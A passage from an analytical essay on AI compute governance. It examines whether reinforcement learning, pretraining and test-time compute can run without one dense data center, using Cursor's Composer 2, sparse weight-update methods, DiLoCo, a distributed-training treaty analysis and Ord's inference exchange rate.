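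The share of the work that left the main site is also easy to overstate. Cassano called it a myth that reinforcement learning spends far more FLOP on inference than on training, and blamed the impression on inefficient open-source software. He said that with well-optimized inference, a developer should need about one chip generating rollouts for every three that train, matching the 2N FLOP per token for inference and 6N for training. On that ratio, only a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement-learning stage could be elsewhere. Dzhulgakov described the conventional division as two-thirds inference and one-third training, so the share that can move depends heavily on the software, with better software keeping more of the run at the dense site. The continued pretraining, which Cassano described as almost at the scale of pretraining, couldn't move to a serving fleet at all.

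### How good the model was

Cursor tested Composer 2 against the leading models of early 2026. The percentages below come from Cursor's own setup, with the developers' published scores in parentheses where Cursor gives them. For Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first figure comes from the test's official leaderboard instead.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
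|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 (77.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 (73.3) | 59.6 (56.2) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |

Composer 2 does best on CursorBench, where it beats every model in the table except GPT-5.4. Cursor has an advantage over its competitors on this test because it designed both the test and the model's training. It built CursorBench from its engineers' coding sessions and runs it with the same tools and setup in which it trained the model. There are still reasonable arguments for such a test. The tasks are private, so they can't have leaked into training data, and they are larger and vaguer than those in public tests, with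 a median of 181 changed lines of code compared with 7 to 10.

Composer 2's results on public tests are less impressive. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored below GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, it beat Opus 4.6's leaderboard score but not the score Anthropic published. Both OpenAI models scored higher than Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench, even though Cursor counted as failures several tasks that OpenAI's safety filters had blocked.

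The setup also changes how much Cursor appears to have added to Kimi K2.5. The very small gain on SWE-bench Multilingual mentioned earlier was over Moonshot's published score. Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than the 65.1 percent that Kimi K2.5 scored in Cursor's setup. The second comparison is fairer in that both models were tested under the same conditions, though only Composer 2 had been trained for them.

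Some of the evidence that the Composer 2 recipe works for coding comes from outside Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, followed the same recipe and ranked third on a coding-agent index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

### Why sending new weights is cheap

Cursor could keep a trillion weights up to date across an ocean, every ten minutes, because a step of reinforcement learning leaves nearly all of them unchanged in the form the rollout fleet uses.

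Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this and worked out the cause. They trained five open models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, for 400 steps each. On average, a step left the 16-bit values of about 99 percent of the weights unchanged, and the figure stayed above 98 percent even in the worst steps.

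One might guess that the training signal only reaches a few weights. In fact about 99 percent of them receive a nonzero signal at each step, and the trainer adjusts almost all of them. The adjustments disappear in rounding. The trainer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which can register very small changes, while the fleet usually runs the model with 16-bit numbers or smaller ones. The common 16-bit format, BF16, has only 128 possible values between one power of two and the next. A change Δw to a weight w therefore shows up in the 16-bit version only if it is roughly as large as

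|Δw| ≈ |w| / 256

For example, neighboring BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. In the experiments, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.000003. The weight would have to move in the same direction for about 20 steps before its BF16 value on the fleet changed. The trainer's 32-bit version accumulates the small changes in the meantime, so they aren't lost.

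Most weights in a language model are between 0.01 and 1 in size, usually too large for a single adjustment to change them visibly. Developers could make larger adjustments, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable when the learning rate went much above 0.000005. The effect is therefore a fairly dependable feature of reinforcement learning rather than a lucky choice of settings. It depends on the fleet using low-precision numbers, and it disappears if the whole system works in 32 bits. Pretraining typically uses much higher learning rates, around 0.0001. By the same rule, a single adjustment of that size could change many weights of up to about 0.026.

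Their method, PULSE, sends the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The receiving site overwrites those weights and gets exactly the same model as it would from a full copy. Miahi and Belilovsky used PULSE in live training runs over the public internet, with rollout machines around the world. For a model with 7 billion weights, the average update was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, about 130 times smaller, and checks after every transfer confirmed that the copies were identical. An earlier project that sent full copies of a 32-billion-weight model between distant sites needed 14 minutes per round.

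Other groups found similar results in larger models. Ruan and colleagues saw between 1 and 3 percent of weights change per step in models with up to 72 billion weights. Fireworks AI reports that more than 98 percent of weights stay the same in the 16-bit versions it has handled. In its example, a full copy of a model is 1,024 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and the average file of changes is 20.3 GiB. Over a 20-gigabit-per-second connection, the full copy would take about 440 seconds to send and the changes about 9. At 1 gigabit per second, the times would be nearly two and a half hours and about three minutes.

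Fireworks sells this service, so it has an interest in making distance look unimportant. Its blog post also reports a lower saving of 94 percent over 50 steps, because the fleet still needs an occasional full copy. The published sizes for trillion-weight models don't quite agree. Cursor's handful of gigabytes is smaller than 20.3 GiB, while Dzhulgakov spoke of changes perhaps 20 times smaller than the model, or about 50 gigabytes. Differences in number format may explain some of this. Any of the three would be small enough for a ten-minute step.

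A rule from Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, shows what delivery time costs. Suppose the trainer takes T seconds per step and uses R rollouts in each, sends out new weights every k steps, and needs B seconds to deliver them. To keep the trainer busy, the fleet has to produce at least

kR / (kT − B)

rollouts per second. If delivery were instant, this would be R/T. With a 10-minute step and new weights after every one, a delivery time of 440 seconds means that the fleet must be 600/160, or 3.75, times as fast. At 60 seconds it needs only 11 percent more capacity. The rule is cautious, since it counts delivery time as lost, while a real fleet can carry on with its old weights until the new ones arrive. But it explains why compression makes such a difference to cost. Without it, distant chips could still do the work, but a developer would need far more of them or would have to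 accept staler rollouts.

Each of these sites has a complete, current copy of the model. The files of changes are useless without the previous version, but every rollout cluster has that version. If a state guarded only the trainer, the same weights would still be in several commercial data centers before training finished.

### Scattered chips and ordinary networks

Two smaller systems test how far a developer can move away from expensive clusters. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion weights with rollouts in up to four regions across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The system sent only the changes to the weights, which made each update 79 times smaller for the 8-billion-weight model. Training speed was within 8.91 percent of that of an ideal setup in a single data center with fast links, and the system generated 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as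 a reserved cluster. Some of that saving comes from rental terms, because providers of tightly linked clusters often demand a commitment of a day or a week, while separate machines from different clouds are available by the hour.

In ECHO-2, Song and colleagues kept the trainer on four Nvidia A100 chips in a data center and generated rollouts on RTX 5090 cards, which are made for gaming PCs. They priced an A100 at $3.06 an hour and an RTX 5090 at $0.35. With an 8-billion-weight model, this setup reached the same accuracy on a mathematics competition as a system that ran entirely on A100s, and cost 33 to 36 percent less. With a 32-billion-weight model it saved only 4.6 percent, but the comparison was harder because the rival system also separated rollouts from training and had an idealized fast network. Most of the saving in the first test may therefore come from moving rollouts to cheaper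 chips, and less from ECHO-2's particular method.

Distance still makes rollouts staler. In the ECHO-2 experiments, results stayed within about 5 percent of an ordinary run when rollouts were up to six steps old, but training broke down at eleven steps. Chen and colleagues had allowed up to sixteen steps in their largest runs, so the limit evidently varies with the model and method, and a developer has to find it by trial.

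These are small models by current standards. ECHO-2 has not yet been tested on models above 70 billion weights, and the largest model in the AuroraRL experiments had 14 billion. A trillion-weight model won't fit on a handful of gaming cards, however fast the network is. Composer 2 provides evidence at full scale, but its work was spread across professional data centers with suitable chips, run by a specialist company. That is enough to matter for the debate about ownership, because the proposal would leave commercial data centers with inference chips in private hands.

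### Borrowing chips while they serve customers

Companies size their serving fleets for peak demand, which leaves chips idle at other times. In a paper on *ROSE*, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real requests to a model with 8 billion weights on eight Nvidia H800 chips. On average, the chips used 18.9 percent of their computing capacity and 14.3 percent of their memory bandwidth or memory capacity (the measurement can be read either way). A test of one small model on eight chips is weak evidence of how busy any company's whole fleet is, but it shows why engineers are tempted to use the idle time.

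Cursor took whole chips away from customers in quiet hours, which works when traffic changes slowly between day and night. But traffic can also jump within seconds. In one of the five-minute windows that Gao and colleagues examined, it rose to more than four times its average. Reloading a model onto a chip takes tens of seconds, so customers would notice the delay.

ROSE instead keeps two models on the same chip, one serving customers and one in training, and runs only one at a time. Before it admits rollout work, the system calculates how much longer customers can wait. Say the target is to begin answering within 500 milliseconds. If a request has been waiting for 100 milliseconds and reading its prompt will take 250, there are 150 milliseconds to spare, and the chip can process a short piece of a rollout first. The system does this calculation for every waiting request and uses the shortest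 spare time. When customers suddenly need more memory, the system halves the memory available to rollouts, cancels some of them and sends that work to other chips.

Gao and colleagues tested ROSE on models with 8 and 32 billion weights. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed set of chips, and the trained models scored about the same. Serving stayed within its targets. 99 percent of requests got their first token within 338 milliseconds on the smaller serving model, where the limit was 500, and within 838 milliseconds on the larger one, where the limit was 1,000. A simpler system that switched chips between the two jobs missed the same targets by a factor of more than two.

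ROSE had more hardware than the systems it beat, since it could borrow up to 16 serving chips on top of 16 for training with the smaller model, and up to 64 on top of 48 with the larger. The experiment therefore shows that borrowed chips can speed up training without harming service to customers, but not that training itself became three times more efficient. The highest speedup also came from a training method whose demand for chips varies a great deal, because it keeps generating rollouts until it has enough groups with both successes and failures. With ordinary GRPO, the average speedups were 1.31 and 1.46 times. The customer requests were replayed from a Microsoft trace, and the experiments did not test live traffic with a trillion-weight model.

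Memory may be the main obstacle at that size. In their paper on *ModelLess*, a system from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that sharing a chip leaves less memory for the customers' model. A guest model of 373 gigabytes would take up a third of the memory on a machine with eight 141-gigabyte chips. Kimi K2.5, at one byte per weight, would take up more than 90 percent of that memory.

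ModelLess puts one model to sleep before waking another, keeping the sleeping model's weights in the machine's main memory so that it can restart in a few seconds. Ant Group's platform sells rollouts alongside live requests and overnight batch jobs. From a week of records covering 1,100 chips, Shi and colleagues estimate that about 38 percent of chip time could go to other work. This is an upper bound that assumes unlimited demand for the spare time and ignores the difficulty of fitting models onto particular machines. The services they studied also received few requests, so a busy chatbot would leave much less spare time. The estimate also depends on models restarting quickly. If a restart took four minutes, less than 8 percent of the time would be usable.

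Shi and colleagues have not yet tested the rollout part of the system end to end. In their records, half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, which is too short for a rollout on a long coding task, but 59 percent of the idle time fell in periods of more than an hour.

When Cursor trains on the reactions of live users, each customer session is also a rollout, so there is no separate rollout fleet to find. The company releases an updated model this way every few hours. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the method is still inefficient and can only improve a model that is already good enough for people to use. Each request produces just one attempt, so there is no group of rollouts to compare. Dzhulgakov called the method the "cherry on top". For now it can supplement conventional reinforcement learning but not replace it.

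### Whether the leading developers work this way

Cursor's practice doesn't establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do the same. Gao and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, itself a leading developer, write that the industry normally uses separate clusters for training and serving, often run by different teams. They say the rollout fleet is usually beside the trainer and shares its fast network. ROSE is a proposal to change that arrangement, and its tests ran on research hardware with replayed traffic.

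Large developers have reasons both to keep rollouts at one site and to spread them across serving clusters. A company that owns a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips can run its rollouts there without matching software across sites or shipping weights between them. It also has less reason to let copies of an unreleased model leave its best-guarded building. But the largest developers also have the largest serving fleets, and so the most idle chips at night, and they control the software on both the training and serving clusters. If they are short of compute, they have a strong reason to use those idle chips.

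Smaller developers can already buy this arrangement. Fireworks AI offers rollouts as a service to teams that keep their own trainer, and names Cursor as a customer. The rollout requests reach the model through the company's regular inference interface, just as customers' questions do. A developer that uses the service needs a dense cluster for the trainer, but it does not have to own the data centers where the rest of the run takes place.

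Cursor, which had shown how much it could do with scattered clusters, has since moved toward larger sites. In June 2026 it announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion weights, pretrained on over 100,000 chips, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, and Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world. Cursor's reasons for the move related to pretraining and a general shortage of compute. A developer that owns a giant cluster can still send rollouts elsewhere, which leaves more of the cluster for the work that has to stay there.

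## Which parts of training still need one dense site

A developer can spread rollouts across many sites because each one runs independently. Calculating new weights is harder to spread out, because thousands of chips work together on every update and normally none can start the next update until all have finished. Pretraining consists entirely of this calculation, and in a reinforcement-learning run it is the trainer's part of the work. The more data the chips exchange, and the more often they exchange it, the more the developer needs a single site.

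### Why a weight update needs fast links

A group of chips has to share each copy of a large model. A trillion weights at two bytes each need fifteen chips with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, before counting anything else training has to store. Some developers split individual matrix multiplications between chips, which must exchange partial results in every layer. Others put different layers on different chips, so each chip needs the output of the one before it. This traffic is so frequent that developers normally keep it inside one building, and much of it inside one rack.

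The groups also exchange and average their gradients before every update. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing which way and how strongly that weight should move. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models.

For a run split between sites, the gradient exchange is the one that has to cross the distance. With N weights at 16 bits each, a connection of B bits per second and a travel delay of L seconds, it takes roughly

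t = L + 16N / B

Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this to a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay. Such a connection could exchange gradients within one second only for models of up to 560 million weights. By the same formula, a model with a trillion weights would take almost 27 minutes per step.

A developer can make exchanges less frequent by putting more text into each batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the added accuracy helps very little. Pretraining steps therefore stay short, at about five seconds in Epoch AI's example.

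The trainer in a reinforcement-learning run has to exchange gradients too. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a model with 32 billion weights has 128 gigabytes of gradients in 32-bit format. At 100 gigabits per second, these would take about 10 seconds to send, twice as long as a five-second pretraining step. But a reinforcement-learning step for Composer 2 took around ten minutes, so one exchange per step would take less than 2 percent of that time. Larger models leave less spare time, since the gradients for a trillion weights would take more than five minutes to send at the same speed. The chips that share a copy of the model also need fast links in either kind of training.

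### One run on several campuses

Companies have already split synchronous training, in which all the chips exchange gradients at every step, between buildings. According to Epoch AI, Google did this for Gemini 2.5, probably with two to four buildings close together. In May 2025, Nvidia tested this on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has said it wants to link large AI data centers in different regions so they can train models together.

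More recent statements suggest that training across several data centers is spreading. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes it as increasingly common, because models are outgrowing single sites. NVIDIA, which sells networks that join sites, says frontier training increasingly requires them. These general descriptions are weaker evidence than an account of a particular frontier run would be.

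Epoch AI worked out the requirements for a much larger run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed that the whole run was pretraining, which is the hardest kind of training to divide among sites.

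The model in the example has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Sending them over links of 6 petabits per second would take 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel through the fiber. Each exchange would take less than 5 percent as long as a step. Even if every chip stopped work during the exchanges, the run would last only about five days longer.

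Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But on land, Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost only $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and about $150 billion for the computing racks.

The batch size is the most uncertain part of the calculation. Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs, and the largest batch DeepSeek used for its V3 model had 63 million tokens, about one-seventeenth of the assumed size. If batches in the hypothetical run could be only a tenth as large as assumed, each step would take about half a second, and the exchange would add as much as 45 percent to that time. More fiber would reduce the added time but would not remove the 24-millisecond delay.

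The study makes a good case that a giant run could be split across 23 sites, but all of them are large. The smallest has about 300 megawatts, which few data centers had reached in 2023. A state that wanted to control such a run would have to watch 23 sites instead of one, though each would be easy to find.

### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces the need for fast links between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. It then sends the total change in its weights,

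Δₘ = θ_start − θₘ

where θ_start is the set of weights all the sites began with and θₘ is what site m has after H steps. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the starting weights, keeping some momentum from earlier rounds. All of them then continue from the new weights. The total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version sends the weights in pieces at different times, so the network never has to carry the whole model at once.

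In both versions, a slow or broken site still delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this delay. A central program combines the updates once enough groups of chips have sent them, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The remaining groups catch up later.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In separate tests on Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. In a simulated run across eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

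The method could also help a company that keeps all its chips in one place. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In Google's simulations, a conventional run of that size spent 40 percent of its chip time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed machines. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 percent. A developer that adopted the method for reliability could then move some of the groups to another site fairly easily.

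Results outside Google have been less impressive. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometers apart. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a version trained in one place. They call their system "operational rather than competitive". They used mismatched chips and separate job queues, which a company with its own data centers could largely avoid.

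Miahi and Belilovsky applied the same idea to the trainer in reinforcement learning. In their method, PULSELoCo, several trainers work separately for a few steps and then exchange only the changes large enough to alter a weight's 16-bit value. Each trainer adds the remaining changes to its next round and sends them once they have built up enough. In tests, trainers sent only 3.6 to 5.2 percent of the values.

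For a model with 7 billion weights and eight steps between exchanges, each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes, compared with 30.5 gigabytes under DiLoCo. Sending full gradients after each step would have taken about 138 times as much data. On a set of mathematics problems, the trained models did about as well as those trained with DiLoCo. The experiments used only four trainers and no model above 7 billion weights, so they were far smaller in scale than Composer 2. The gap between exchanges also can't grow very much, because the rollout fleet receives new weights only when the trainers combine their work, so a longer gap makes the rollouts staler.

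### Training without any large site

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers a more extreme case, in which a developer has no large site. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI. The paper tests the institute's proposed treaty, under which governments would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It assumes that every site stays below this limit and has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and that a run can last about two years.

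The paper estimates how much centralized training would produce an equally good model:

C_quality = C × η × χ

C is the number of operations the chips perform, η is the share of that work that remains useful after losses from distributing the training, and χ is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size.

Several losses go into η. The loss from going longer between exchanges is fairly small, about 9 percent for a model with 250 billion weights and 50 steps between exchanges. Compressing the updates 150-fold adds another 1 percent. The loss from averaging many separately trained copies is usually much larger, because the average of two good sets of weights may be worse than either. In most of Rahman's modeled runs, averaging causes the largest loss and leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the compute useful.

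The penalty χ arises because a small site doesn't have enough memory to hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. The table shows the cheapest setups Rahman found.

| Training compute after distribution losses (FLOP) | Equivalent compute in an efficient central run (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
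| 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The first row's compute is slightly above its target because the cheapest setup overshoots it. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, Rahman estimates that distributed training costs about three times as much as centralized training. Going from the second row to the last multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the equivalent compute by only 3.3.

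Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models" without any site large enough to require registration. The table only weakly supports this. The last run in the table would cross California's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the resulting model would be about as good as one from an efficient central run with GPT-4's compute. Newer training methods would make it better than GPT-4 itself, but it would still have less than a third of the effective compute that the paper gives for GPT-5. Rahman argues that the size penalty is too harsh for models that are only moderately overtrained, since developers like small models that are cheap to run. This is fair for the smaller runs, but the last model trains on 51 times as much text as would be efficient for its size.

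The efficiency estimates are also a big extrapolation. Rahman fitted them to experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, whereas the largest run in the table has more than 2,000 copies. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10^26. It matched Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, with much less training text. This result was somewhat better than the assumptions originally behind the estimates, so they could be too pessimistic in some respects. But they also assume an unlimited supply of good training text.

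The two-year limit also depends on the treaty. A long run makes sense only if competitors improve slowly, because otherwise a later run with better chips and methods will overtake it. At current rates of progress, the formula Rahman uses gives a maximum useful length of about four and a half months.

Rahman finds that a regulator would struggle to detect small sites with the methods that reveal very large ones. He recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting sites at short notice. Distributed training needs more hardware and staff than an equivalent central run, so investigators have more purchases to trace and more people might come forward.

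The paper's assumptions are stricter than the ownership argument requires. A state that took over only the largest clusters would leave many medium-sized data centers in private hands, where developers could use them openly. Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly when each site can be larger. The realistic alternative to a giant cluster is therefore a group of commercial data centers with good connections, which falls between his scenario and Epoch AI's.

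### Why companies keep building very large sites

A run that is possible at several sites may still be cheaper at one. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus whenever they can get enough power there. Links between sites add points of failure and complicate the software, and building in several states means dealing with different permits and regulators. A dense cluster can also run any training method, including future ones that need too much communication for a scattered cluster.

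Power is the main reason to split a training run across sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are reluctant to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expected single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and groups of sites once a cluster exceeded 10 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus campus in Memphis has reached 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 AI chips, according to Heffernan's *Musk and Colossus* (2026). After training Composer 2 across several regions, Cursor turned to the campus's newer cluster, Colossus 2, to train Grok 4.5, which it released with SpaceX's AI division in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a broader model than Composer, trained on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's own product. The announcement does not name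 the training site, but Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had told customers that the joint model was training from scratch at Colossus, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*.

handyai reports in the newsletter *Model Drop* that Grok 4.5 scored 54 on a general index from Artificial Analysis, 16 points more than the previous Grok. That put it fourth, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60, Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. We can't tell from this result how much the large site contributed, because Cursor's data and engineers also contributed to the new model.

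The run probably used only a small part of the campus. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that training used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Cursor mentioned more than 100,000 chips in June, but the two figures may cover different stages. Even 100,000 chips would be about 15 percent of the campus total. They would need roughly 270 megawatts at the power use Epoch AI assumes for the previous generation of chips, a little less than the smallest site in Epoch AI's hypothetical network.

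SpaceX uses the rest for other models and for customers. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion weights and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), another Chinese news report. SpaceX also supplies Anthropic with computing power under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it leases to Anthropic and Google, and may have to choose between its own models and these customers as its needs grow.

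So far, having the largest site has not put SpaceX ahead. 凤凰网 reports that Grok 5, which SpaceX had planned to release in early 2026, was still not out in December. In November, Musk said Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, which is a SpaceX tenant.

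## Test-time compute: how far it can replace training compute

A developer that can't use the largest clusters can instead use more compute each time it runs a model. This test-time compute doesn't change the model's weights and can run in the same data centers that serve customers. If it could make up for a much smaller training run, the fourth premise of the ownership argument would fail, because a developer could reach the frontier without the largest clusters. Researchers roughly agree on how much test-time compute replaces a given amount of training, but they disagree about how much training it can replace before adding more stops helping.

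### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to have the model generate more text before it answers. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 tries an approach in text, detects an error and starts again. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so generating 100 times as many tokens takes roughly 100 times as much compute.

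A user can also run the model many times on the same task and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 500. The user still has to find the attempt that worked. Tests can do this for code and proof checkers for mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan.

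*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying the formula to a model's average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20 percent of attempts and another in none. Its average is 10 percent, so the formula predicts 88 percent success with 20 attempts. The true figure is 49 percent, because the model almost always solves the first problem within 20 attempts and never solves the second.

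Teams of agents combine both methods. An agent is a model that works in many steps and uses tools, for example to run code or search documents. In a team, agents try different approaches at the same time and share partial results, so later work can build on earlier work.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest public example is from September 2026, when OpenAI used a team of agents to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean,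 a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it by far the most important proof an AI model had produced.

OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.

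The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

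This is a lot of money for one answer but very little compute compared with training. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it had 200 billion active parameters, generating 130 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Agents also use compute to read each other's work, but even ten times the total would be about half a percent of such a run. The agents didn't need a dense cluster either. An ordinary internet connection could carry the text they exchanged, which came to 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or about nine per second across all agents.

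The run is much weaker evidence that test-time compute can replace training. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. Nobody has published what happens when 10,000 agents with a weaker model try the same problem. OpenAI also started after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumors were about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had actually solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Willison, they had worked for almost a year and used Claude and Codex heavily, mostly with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. So two experts with weaker models had come fairly close, although their own skill presumably made up for much of the difference in model capability.

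### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord made the best-known argument that test-time compute could undermine controls on training. His essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Each tenfold increase in inference has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^0.7, or about five. In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. That is four tenfold increases, equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(0.7 × 4), or 10^2.8. The model therefore performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27.

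The coefficient of 0.7 is a midpoint that Ord took from earlier studies, in which ten times as much inference improved performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version for the research group GovAI, drops the formula but keeps the example, and equates every tenfold increase in inference with 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Over four orders of magnitude, that range puts the model at about 10^26 to 10^28.

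Whether this saves compute depends on how many questions the developer wants to answer. Suppose the 10^24 FLOP model has about 91 billion parameters, which follows from the usual guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter. Ord takes 1,000 tokens as a typical answer, so 10,000 times the inference means 10 million tokens, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per answer. Training a 10^27 FLOP model would use as much compute as about 550 million of these answers. A developer with a few hundred hard problems would save nearly all the compute needed for the larger training run, while a company with a popular chatbot could use up that saving within days.

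Ord similarly concludes that if a model needs 100 times the inference to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks at that level. This would limit the economic effect of a model that relied on test-time compute more than it would limit misuse, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few very good answers.

Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help. He expects developers to keep raising the plateau, and notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, without its performance leveling off. But o3 and o1-mini are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't show what o1-mini could have done with 10,000 times its usual compute.

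### A test against published scores

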